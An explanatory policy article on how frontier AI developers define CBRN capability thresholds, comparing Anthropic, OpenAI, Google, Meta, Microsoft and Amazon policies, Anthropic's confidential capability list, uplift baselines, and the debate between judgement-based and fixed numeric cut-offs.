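# Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capability thresholds for AI models: choosing the cut-off and keeping capability lists confidential

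## What a CBRN capability threshold is, and what has been kept confidential

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. The term covers weapons that poison people, spread disease or natural toxins, or scatter radioactive material, as well as nuclear bombs. Governments tend to treat the four together because each can cause large-scale harm and depends on materials and expertise that states try to control.

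Several companies that build the most capable AI models have promised to put stronger protections around a model once it could significantly help someone obtain or use a CBRN weapon. The level of ability at which that promise takes effect is a *capability threshold*. Developers publish their thresholds in fairly general terms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that it also keeps a list of specific capabilities of concern and treats that list as sensitive.

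Most of the public argument about CBRN is about biology, and companies' safety policies differ in which of the four domains they cover. When Anthropic (2023) first used the abbreviation in its safety policy, it added that some of the domains would become more or less relevant over time. METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon name all four domains, OpenAI and Meta name only chemical and biological threats, and two smaller developers, Magic and G42, name only biological ones.

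### What a model could add

A general-purpose model answers questions and carries out tasks on almost any subject. It cannot supply materials or equipment, but it can supply knowledge, including the kind that trained people usually have and beginners struggle to get from a book, which cannot correct a reader's misunderstanding. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a large international review, general-purpose systems can answer technical questions and help people with practical difficulties, which lowers the barriers to harmful work. The same help is useful to a student working on vaccines, so a developer cannot simply remove it.

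How much this changes the real danger is less certain. The review, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), concludes that controlled studies and newer tests suggest AI systems can help substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but that larger studies need to confirm this. It also describes an ongoing dispute over whether AI most helps novices or people who already have expertise and would only work faster. More recently, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites an international expert consensus that improving models are reducing the expertise needed for biological misuse. This expert judgement deserves weight, but it does not measure how many more people could succeed.

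### Uplift and the baseline

*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from an AI model. It can be expressed as the chance of success with the model minus the chance without it, for the same kind of person with the same time and money. A model that accurately recites a textbook gives almost no uplift, because the person could have read the textbook instead, so a dangerous-sounding answer is weak evidence of uplift by itself.

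Nobody can measure those two chances for a real weapon, so researchers use substitutes. One is the uplift study, a controlled trial that compares what people achieve with the model to what a comparable group achieves without it. One company framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for this method.

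*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes conflicting uses of the word "uplift". Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, count any gain in human performance from access to AI as uplift. The UK's AI institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. Anthropic uses the word for CBRN risks but doesn't define how to measure it. OpenAI rarely uses the term, and has used it to mean the improvement of one model version over another, with no reference to human performance.

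Evaluators measure uplift against a *baseline*, the resources a person would have without the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. Later versions compare full access to the model with the online resources available in 2023. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, uses the tools available in 2021.

The old baseline date is deliberate. If developers compared each new model with its predecessor, or with what rivals already offered, small increases in help to a would-be attacker could add up to a large one without any single release looking like much of a change. Anthropic gave a version of this reason in 2023, when it excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom". The drawback is that the comparison gets harder to run every year. Volunteers in 2026 cannot easily go back to the internet of 2023, and they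 may use things they have already learned from a chatbot. Anthropic concedes in its policy that the comparison is hard to make in practice, and offers it mainly to clarify what the threshold means.

### If a model can do this, then protect it like that

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. Anthropic (2026), in a post about the third version of its framework, described the original idea as a set of if-then commitments, under which the developer must have certain protections in place if a model passes a certain level of ability.

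Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, separates capability thresholds, which determine when protections must rise, from required safeguards, which determine the standard those protections must meet. The CBRN-3 threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons. A model that reaches it must have the protections of ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels. These include deployment protections against misuse by users and security protections against non-state attackers stealing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anthropic set a threshold at this level because it believes such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and it sees no clear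 reason to expect defences to improve to match. A higher threshold, CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025, concerns help to moderately resourced state programmes.

Anthropic first checks whether a new model is notably more capable than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if it has four times the effective compute (a measure that combines raw computation with better algorithms), or if six months of improvements in how people get results out of a model have accumulated. For a qualifying model, staff carry out a comprehensive assessment and must show that the model is sufficiently far below the threshold. If they cannot, the company acts as though the model had crossed it, upgrades to ASL-3, and separately checks that the higher ASL-4 protections are unnecessary.

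Under that last rule, a developer can raise its safeguards simply because it can't rule out that a model is dangerous. An announcement of heightened safeguards therefore doesn't necessarily mean the developer has concluded that the model is dangerous. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank briefing on the international review, says that in 2025 major developers released models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. In addition to the threshold itself, there is thus a lower cut-off, where the developer can no longer be confident that a model is below the threshold.

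The format has spread well beyond Anthropic. Sixteen companies promised to publish such policies at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four joined later. By December 2025, METR counted twelve published policies, nine of them with capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are expected to set measurable risk tiers.

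### The threshold, the tests and the list

People often say "threshold" when they mean one of its neighbours, and the confusion matters once confidentiality comes in.

Anthropic's published threshold depends on the word "significantly", so two careful readers could disagree about whether a given model meets it. The *cut-off* is the exact point at which a threshold counts as crossed, whether a number or somebody's judgement fixes it. A developer can publish a threshold without specifying the cut-off. Companies differ in how much their wording leaves unspecified, and even in the kind of person they imagine the model helping.

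Tests, or evaluations, provide evidence about how close a model is to a threshold. Anthropic defines them as early warnings that should trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level, and its staff use the results in a capability report to argue that the model is still far enough from that level. Passing or failing any one test therefore doesn't establish whether a model is under or over the threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic made the threshold less dependent on specific tests when it stopped relying on tests named in advance, which it said might miss emerging risks or prove overly cautious. Some testers publish detailed results and others publish very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some withhold results entirely because they are sensitive.

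A *capability list* is a developer's or government's non-public list of specific abilities or topics that would call for stronger safeguards. It is more specific than the published threshold but less specific than the individual tests. If the published threshold doesn't define "significantly help", the developer's list presumably does, at least partly.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also describes a second, public list, which is unrelated to the confidential CBRN material. It covers capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but for which Anthropic had not yet worked out a threshold. Its only entry is cyber operations.

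### The footnote

Anthropic mentions the confidential list in footnote 20, attached to CBRN-3 in an appendix of detailed definitions. The footnote begins, "We are uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". Anthropic says it keeps an up-to-date list of "specific CBRN capabilities of concern" that it would respond to with stronger protections. It treats these lists as sensitive, but plans to share them with organisations such as AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum.

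Anthropic plans to share the material but gives no date and does not say what the recipients would do with it. It refers to both "a current list" and "these lists", so it is unclear how many documents there are. It is also unclear whether one listed capability would be enough to trigger stronger protections or whether several would have to appear together. Anthropic updates the list privately. It undertakes to publish any change to the policy before it takes effect and to record it in a changelog, but the footnote contains no such promise for the list. The company could in principle move its working cut-off without changing any public text. Nothing published suggests that it has done so to weaken a safeguard.

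The public text could also be clearer. The main table defines CBRN-3 as the ability to help people create or obtain *and* deploy a weapon, while the appendix defines it as the ability to help them obtain, produce *or* deploy one. A model that helped with only one of these would seem to meet the appendix's definition but not the main table's. Perhaps everyone at Anthropic reads the two the same way, but a more specific list is one way to resolve the ambiguity.

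The footnote predates version 2.2, the best-known version, which dates from May 2025. The same words appear as footnote 21 in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on 15 October 2024, and as footnote 20 in version 2.1, the March revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). The May update changed only which company insiders the security standard had to guard against.

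The first version, from 19 September 2023, has no such footnote but already shows the thinking behind it. Anthropic planned to identify the most worrying threats, define which capabilities would raise the risk past an unacceptable level, and then design tests for those capabilities. It said it was not yet publishing its first work of this kind but would look to share what was useful and safe with "relevant parties", such as those facing similar deployment decisions. It also warned of fundamental disagreements at every layer, including over what increase in risk is meaningful, so the uncertainty it acknowledged in 2024 was not new. The footnote added that a list existed and named some of its intended readers.

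Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July 2026, now sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, and its threshold table no longer includes the footnote.

### The intended readers

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models. The two mentioned most often are in the UK and the US. The UK AI Security Institute, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* notes. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which also had "safety" in its original name, is part of the Department of Commerce. Both began as technical bodies that tested models by agreement with developers, without the power to block a release.

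Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as a non-profit industry body, and its members are large AI developers. Sharing a list with the Forum could mean sharing it with Anthropic's competitors, who face the same decisions about their own models. Anthropic says that conversations through the Forum had already helped it choose which capabilities to prioritise.

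### Where people divide

Someone can accept the if-then structure and still object to how a developer has filled it in. Much of the disagreement is about where to set the threshold, who may see the details, and who checks.

Some people prefer to define the threshold with a broad description that experts apply case by case, because the science changes and no single measure captures the danger. Others want a number fixed in advance, because a company under commercial pressure can interpret a word like "significantly" to suit itself. The main question is whether anyone can yet measure uplift accurately enough to make such a number reliable.

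Who may see the details is a separate question, because even an agreed cut-off might be unwise to publish. A list of the capabilities a developer fears most could show an attacker what to pursue, but outsiders would need that list to judge whether the developer is worrying about the right things. Access could be limited to the company, extended to governments or rival developers, or opened to everyone.

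A government tester could hold the capability list and still have no say over the decision, and an auditor could confirm that a company followed its own procedure without assessing whether the threshold was sensible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provides for roughly this kind of audit. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company kept to its main procedural commitments, but the policy expressly excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review.

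## The view that thresholds should be worded broadly and applied by judgement

Most developers describe the dangerous ability in a sentence or two, test the model in several ways, and leave senior staff to decide whether the model fits the description. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft says it prefers qualitative thresholds because they offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while people are still learning how to assess these risks.

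There is a serious defence of wording thresholds broadly and applying them by judgement, although the practice invites cynicism because it gives a company wide discretion in judging its own compliance. The defence starts with how badly the alternatives work.

### The alternatives to a description

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of the types of threshold. The simplest is a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used to train a model. It is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from less computation. A compute threshold could miss small models with dangerous skills and leave testers with too many harmless large models to evaluate, so the Forum would use it at most as a first filter.

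A risk threshold states the largest acceptable chance of a given amount of harm, which is the quantity people care about. Aviation regulators use failure data to set limits of this kind, such as a maximum probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI developers have no comparable record, and when they do put numbers on these risks, they often get them by consulting experts, as the Forum acknowledged in a later report, *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Malicious users also adapt to obstacles, unlike mechanical faults. How much risk is acceptable is partly a political question, and the Forum doesn't think developers should settle it alone.

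The remaining options are capability thresholds and outcome-based thresholds, which are based on how much a model would contribute to a given catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum sees both as compromises between compute thresholds and risk thresholds. Capability thresholds have been the usual choice for some time, and METR found them in every policy it compared in August 2024. Their weakness is that they leave out context. A model that anybody can download might pose quite different dangers from one with the same abilities that only vetted researchers can use.

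A developer could still define a capability threshold precisely by naming a test and a score, and some people want something close to that. The main argument against this is that tests become outdated faster than the dangers they are meant to measure. When Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, it explained that the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to keep approving them. In the same 2024 revision, it dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature for anyone to determine how large the buffer should be. Microsoft screens its models with general benchmarks and accepts a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so any benchmark will eventually stop qualifying as models improve.

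A description doesn't go out of date in that way. Meta, in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, argues that the catastrophes it wants to prevent are more stable than the abilities of any particular model. A description also covers routes to harm that nobody thought to test for. If a model helped beginners in an unforeseen way, a company bound by the description would have to treat it as over the threshold, even if the model's test scores were low enough for a company bound only by scores to truthfully report a pass.

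The evidence also comes from different kinds of test, which can conflict. A model might beat experts on a written test and still be of little use to volunteers in a laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), concluded that a single evaluation is unlikely to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that it remains unclear which combination would. Amazon takes much the same view in its framework. Without an agreed formula for combining the results, someone has to judge what they show together.

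Anthropic concedes that this flexibility has a price. One developer's idea of good risk assessment, it writes, "may be very different from another's".

### What the companies agree on

In its May 2025 brief, the Frontier Model Forum compared the biological thresholds of its six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and found that they differed only slightly. Broadly, a model crosses the threshold if it can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they have. The Forum calls this the "non-expert uplift" threshold and, drawing also on discussions with academics and government participants, describes it as an emerging consensus.

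The agreement is real, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem because the Forum is an industry body describing its own members, who all read one another's policies. The agreement makes the policies easier to compare but doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place.

The Forum also notes that information alone may not overcome practical obstacles, such as getting access to a laboratory and dangerous materials. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards. On this reading, a company that says its model has crossed the threshold is claiming that it should now take more care, which is a much smaller claim than that a beginner could use the model to build a weapon. Broad wording is easier to defend for the smaller claim.

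The shared sentence still leaves several things for each company to decide, and each decision moves the line.

### Whose ability, and how much

A threshold has to assume a particular kind of user. A complete beginner needs more help than a trained scientist, so a model must be more capable to bring the beginner to success. Microsoft therefore rates a model as high risk if it gives meaningful help with a known CBRN threat to someone with, for example, a STEM education (science, technology, engineering or mathematics). A model that significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person is rated critical, one level up.

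The labels can mislead, because companies describe roughly the same person in different ways. Microsoft calls its STEM-educated person "medium-skilled". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "novice" for anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's threshold refers to someone with an undergraduate science degree. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, refers to people by their resources, as "low to medium resourced actors". That wording could cover both a rich beginner and a virologist with little money, who would need very different help from a model.

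The companies differ most on how they treat help to experts. The Frontier Model Forum found full consensus among its members only on measuring uplift for low-skilled people, although several also watch for help to people with doctorates. If AI mostly speeds up those who already have expertise, as one side of the dispute described earlier believes, the agreed threshold covers the less important case. OpenAI places a model that "lowers barriers to experts" in its lowest tier. Microsoft allows ordinary deployment of a model that gives an expert some help with a known threat. Meta includes a scenario in which a skilled and well-resourced group obtains a high-impact weapon equivalent to known ones. A model that was very useful to trained biologists and nearly useless to everyone else could therefore cross Meta's threshold but not OpenAI's or Microsoft's.

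In May 2025 every Frontier Model Forum member also qualified the amount of uplift with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum admits that these words leave developers to use their judgement and make companies hard to compare, and it suggests that developers agree on a definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises OpenAI's 2025 policy because the High threshold for biological and chemical threats doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Presumably nobody at OpenAI has either extreme in mind, but the wording allows both, and OpenAI kept it in its newer framework.

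Help can also take different forms, and the Frontier Model Forum counts a meaningful reduction in the expertise, resources or time a person needs. A model might let a determined person finish in three months instead of a year without changing whether they succeed. That could be significant if a longer project is more likely to attract police attention, but the published definitions don't settle whether it is.

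Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. Under Meta's previous policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, the test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so a model could fall short of the threshold if another tool would have served as well. Meta now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute", which is a considerably lower bar. Meta announced the new version as "significantly updated and more rigorous", which is fair on this point. In the older version, Meta also promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and it couldn't mitigate the risk. Under the new one, development can proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which could amount to the same thing, depending on how strictly Meta reads "acceptable".

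### Compared with what

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. If a new model can do exactly what a rival's downloadable model already does, its uplift may be large compared with the tools of 2021 but close to zero compared with today's, since an attacker could use the rival's model instead.

The Frontier Model Forum sees drawbacks in both approaches and regards the choice between them as open. Comparing models with today's tools allows what it calls "risk creep", the gradual build-up described earlier. A fixed standard avoids this, but it may put a careful company at a disadvantage if others keep weaker safeguards, and it doesn't account for changes in the world unrelated to AI.

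Its members' baselines fall across the range. OpenAI's is unlimited access to the tools of 2021, and Google's is a world without generative AI. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools available now, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon refers to "other publicly available research or tools" and gives internet search as its example. A competitor's chatbot is also a publicly available tool, so Amazon's baseline might move every year.

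Meta appears to have changed its position on whether to count other AI models as existing resources. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum reported that Meta looked for outcomes nobody could achieve with existing resources, "including other frontier models". Under its current framework, Meta looks for outcomes that people can't achieve with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI". Under the earlier approach, a rival's dangerous model made Meta's own look less dangerous, which the new wording should prevent.

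A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as ordinary models improve. Eventually all the leading ones will offer far more than a person could find in 2021. The threshold will then no longer distinguish between them, and the company will have to rely on a higher one.

A strict baseline in the threshold doesn't guarantee a strict decision about release, because developers can take competitors' models into account later. Google leaves these models out when it defines the threshold, but it may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. Its reasoning is that a release adds little risk if similar models are already available with few protections. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the 2025 policies of OpenAI and Anthropic also allowed them to reconsider their safeguards if another developer released a comparable model without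 equivalent protections, provided they remained more protective than that developer.

### Which weapons, and under what conditions

The fear with known weapons is that many more people could get hold of something only a few can make now, and with novel weapons that a small, capable group could produce something worse than anything that exists. Helping with a novel weapon takes a more capable model, so companies usually put it at a higher level and imagine an expert using it. Meta separates three outcomes: medium-impact known weapons for people of low or moderate skill, high-impact weapons equivalent to known ones for skilled groups, and novel biological weapons. Amazon has a single threshold, for non-experts, that covers both known and new weapons, with no separate one for a model that helps only leading scientists.

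The last choice is how far to account for real-world feasibility. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* notes that physical access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. A developer that counts such barriers will set a higher threshold than one that considers only knowledge. Amazon's threshold requires that the model enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon. On a natural reading, a model that helped an occasional beginner succeed by luck would fall below it. Google's threshold refers instead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so a model that slightly raised many people's chances of success could meet this threshold even if most of them still failed.

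The Frontier Model Forum would go further and take account of protections outside AI, at any step towards an attack. This makes the estimate more realistic, but it also means that an unchanged model could cross the threshold because somebody else's controls got weaker, which an AI company is not especially well placed to notice.

### The current wordings

The Frontier Model Forum published its comparison in May 2025. Anthropic, Google and Meta have since rewritten their thresholds. OpenAI and Microsoft have issued new documents with nearly the same CBRN wording, and Amazon's text dates from February 2025.

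| Company and version | Main threshold | Other levels | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and deploy, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could develop and deploy a novel weapon | None stated for the main threshold; for novel weapons, the best AI models of 2023 |
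| OpenAI, 2026 | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" (help they would otherwise lack) to create known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the work on a biological threat with no human intervention | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google, April 2026 | Gives low to medium resourced actors CBRN uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | A lower level for attacks that could do significant but not severe harm | No generative AI |
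| Meta, 2026 | Could "substantially contribute" to a chemical or biological threat scenario | A critical level, for risk that arises during development or that Meta cannot mitigate in the planned release | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Meaningful uplift to a medium-skilled person with a known CBRN threat, or to an expert with a novel one | Critical: the same for an expert with a highly dangerous novel threat, or far lower barriers for a low-skilled person with a known one | Tools available now, including open-weight models |
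| Amazon, February 2025 | Expert-level, interactive instruction that gives a non-expert "material uplift" to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | None | Other publicly available research or tools |

Google's revision is the most striking. In the version the Frontier Model Forum quoted, a model had to "significantly assist" a low-resourced actor and substantially increase that actor's ability to cause a mass casualty event. The current wording doesn't specify how much the model must help, so the threshold depends entirely on the resulting harm. Google ties that harm to "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe, so outsiders can follow Google's reasoning but can't repeat the calculation.

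OpenAI also uses "CBRN" as the name of a risk category in which both upper tiers concern only biological and chemical threats. It says this is because much of what a person would need to know to build a nuclear weapon is classified, the materials and equipment are hard to get, and nobody can study the problem fully outside a classified setting. OpenAI says it will keep developing threat models for nuclear and radiological risks and will consult national security bodies about how to assess them.

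### From CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 to the thresholds of 2026

Changes to Anthropic's policy show what broad wording allows. The February 2026 rewrite replaced CBRN-3 and CBRN-4 with one threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones.

The non-novel threshold keeps most of CBRN-3, including the same sort of person and the phrase "significantly help". Anthropic now uses "and" throughout, so a model must help someone both to make or obtain a weapon and to deploy it. This removes the earlier conflict between the main table and the appendix. The weapon must also have serious potential for catastrophic damage. However, the new entry omits some useful detail, including a time limit and a baseline for comparison. As the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in 2025, CBRN-3 assumed an attacker with funding, up to a year to spend and no specialised expertise at the start, and compared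 the model's help with the online resources available in 2023.

The novel threshold has changed much more. CBRN-4 covered models that could substantially raise what a state programme could do, and Anthropic's examples included speeding up existing work. Anthropic now asks whether the model can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing a new weapon. Footnotes specify that the weapon's consequences would have to be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse, that the team developing it might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and that the experts the model would replace might number in the hundreds worldwide.

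The threshold has probably risen in one respect and fallen in another. A model must be more capable to cross it because replacing a world-leading specialist for an entire project is harder than speeding up a programme that already has experts. But the hypothetical team no longer has to belong to a state, so the threshold now covers groups that CBRN-4 left out. The baseline is also unusual because it is a world with the best AI models of 2023 rather than a world with none.

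Part of this wording dates only from version 3.3 (26 May 2026), in which Anthropic revised the novel threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". That is a respectable reason, and defenders of broad wording want companies to be free to make this kind of correction. But the changelog gives no further explanation, so readers can't tell from it what the previous version got wrong or whether the change moved any model across the threshold.

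Anthropic gives no reason, in the policy or its changelog, for leaving radiological and nuclear weapons out of the new table. Its reasons may have been the same as OpenAI's. The omission has limited practical effect because the policy covers only catastrophic risks, and Anthropic has a separate usage policy for other kinds of misuse. Still, a model that significantly helped somebody with a radiological weapon would have crossed CBRN-3 but would not cross either of the thresholds that replaced it.

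### When a developer cannot rule it out

Broad wording would be much weaker without a rule for doubtful cases. Suppose the staff who assess a model think there is a one-in-five chance that it is over the threshold. The company would add safeguards if it had to rule the danger out, but would do nothing if it waited for proof.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took the second course. OpenAI reports that it, too, has treated doubtful models as having reached a new threshold "out of an abundance of caution", even without direct evidence that they had. Its use of tests fits this approach. OpenAI sets performance levels in advance, and some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. After a high score, OpenAI looks at further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help, and makes a "holistic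 judgment".

The rule largely answers the complaint that companies will interpret vague words to suit themselves, because it counts uncertainty against release. It also gives companies a reason to test well, since poor tests can rule out very little. The result may irritate legitimate users, as researchers can run into restrictions on a model that was never dangerous.

Higher thresholds bring stricter requirements. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in force beside the newer document, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical threshold, it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI has applied the Critical rule in a case involving hacking rather than weapons. It announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model.

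The rule has its own weakness in the phrase "rule out". Nobody can exclude every possibility, so staff have to decide how small a chance they may ignore, and the frameworks give no figure. OpenAI also presents the practice as an example of what it has done and does not promise to do it every time.

Anthropic has since changed which claim needs a strong argument. In version 3.4 it undertakes to discuss, in periodic risk reports, whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. The strong argument must now show that, given the safeguards in place, users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but says it can't guarantee it. The new standard is arguably closer to what the public cares about. It also makes the exact position of the capability threshold less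 important, because weak safeguards can undermine the argument whichever side of the threshold the model is on.

### The grey area below the line

Most of these thresholds describe an outcome in which someone obtains a working weapon with a model's help. Developers cannot ethically test for that outcome, so they have only partial evidence, such as the model's knowledge, its planning or the help it gives volunteers on harmless tasks.

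Critics argue that partial evidence of this kind favours the answer "not crossed". Staff need evidence about the whole undertaking to show that a model has crossed the threshold, but only one part where the model failed or the evidence is thin to show that it hasn't. This can happen without bad faith. As a result, a wide range of models are plainly worrying but officially below the threshold.

The argument is much weaker when a company treats every doubtful model as over the threshold. It still applies when the company must be persuaded that a model has crossed, and Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold seems open to this problem because it requires the model to replace an expert for the whole project. Anthropic has been cautious and extended protections to a model it judged to be below that threshold, but it did so at its own discretion, and a company under more commercial pressure could decide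 differently.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, outside evaluators scored every company below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. They objected to words such as "severe" and "acceptable" being used without measurable conditions. They would have accepted qualitative conditions as well as numbers, so defenders of broad wording can't dismiss the objection as a demand for false precision.

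One proposed remedy keeps the broad thresholds as red lines and adds *intermediate warning levels* below them. Each level would concern a particular bottleneck where would-be attackers usually get stuck, and would depend on something a developer can observe, such as how much faster volunteers finish a task with the model or how often a person has to correct the model's work. The company would commit in advance to the result that triggers each response. It could no longer use missing evidence about the rest of an attacker's project as a reason to wait, and it would have to explain any decision not to act.

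This is a good idea with two difficulties. The first is that somebody still has to choose the levels, and nobody knows how faster volunteers relate to actual danger. Skills that any decent biology assistant needs might trip an early level. The second is that publishing a set of bottlenecks would come close to publishing the capability list that Anthropic has kept confidential. Anthropic's list may already work as a set of warning levels, but outsiders can't tell. If it does, the advance commitment, a large part of the idea's appeal, binds the company only in private.

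Google already does something similar by setting an *alert threshold* slightly before each critical capability level, based on test results, expert opinion and other information. A model should trigger the alert if it might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google then assesses how close the model is, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. Google can therefore start a formal process without first concluding that a model has reached the critical level.

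This only partly answers the critics. An alert threshold mainly provides extra time, and Google doesn't state in its framework where any of these thresholds is set. If Google decides that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but it gives up much of the discipline of committing in advance.

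In April 2026 Google also introduced a lower "tracked" level for CBRN, which applies when a model creates a material risk of attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. This brings safeguards in earlier by lowering the amount of harm required, whereas the critics want to lower the amount of proof required. When it is unclear whether a model could enable a severe attack, the decision is still a matter of judgement, and Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

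## The view that cut-offs should be numbers fixed in advance

Some critics of qualitative thresholds want companies to commit to a figure before they test a model. A company might announce that it will treat a model as over the threshold if volunteers who use it score at least 25 points higher than volunteers who don't. Staff would still have to design the tests and run them properly. But after seeing the results, they couldn't decide that 25 points was less significant than they had thought.

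A company usually interprets its results after it has paid to train the model and wants to launch it. If staff still have to decide what "significantly" means at that point, even honest people may favour the reading that allows the release. A convenient number is harder to choose months earlier, when nobody knows how the model will score.

Numbers also help outsiders to compare companies and check their decisions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), a set of proposals from the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a threshold should be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to reach the same verdict. Numbers could also make the law easier to enforce. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although it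 is legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had misapplied the word "significantly", but could much more easily prove that it had released a model scoring 30 points without the safeguards it had promised at 25.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, published specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework but left them out of the final version in August 2025. A month earlier it had released Grok 4, whose results on hacking tests exceeded the draft's limits. The limits were only a draft, and those Grok 4 exceeded had nothing to do with weapons. But because the draft gave numbers, outsiders could see exactly what xAI had given up, which they couldn't have done if it had said "meaningful". The episode also exposes a weakness in the argument for fixed numbers, since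 a company can escape its own limit by deleting it.

Many supporters of fixed thresholds don't want companies to set them alone. Raman and colleagues want regulators to set the limits and developers to show that they are within them. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) likewise argued that voluntary safeguards are not enough and called for clear triggers for action before a crisis. These triggers don't have to be numbers, though a number is the most obvious way to make a trigger clear.

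### Two kinds of number

A risk threshold, as described in the previous section, might be a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. This example comes from SaferAI, which produced the assessment of company frameworks. A *test threshold* sets a score that a model must not reach, or a limit on how much better people may do with the model than without it.

A simple calculation shows how the two are related. Suppose that people make *A* serious attempts at an attack each year, that each attempt succeeds with probability *p₀* without the model, and that the model raises this to *p₁*. If the model doesn't change the number of attempts, the expected number of extra successful attacks per year is

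*A* × (*p₁* − *p₀*).

A test threshold covers only the part in brackets. Suppose a model adds 25 percentage points to the chance that a serious attempt succeeds. If somebody makes one attempt a century, the model adds about one successful attack every 400 years. With one attempt a year, it adds about one every four years. The test result is the same in both cases, but the risk differs a hundredfold, even before counting how many people each attack would harm. A test threshold is much easier to check, but it doesn't account for how often people make attempts.

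Raman and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Leonie Koessler and others, note that a risk threshold should be stricter if it covers a shorter period or fewer kinds of harm. A 1% chance of catastrophe per year is far more dangerous than a 1% chance per century, and a company that allows itself a 1% chance from biology alone can still accept more risk from other sources.

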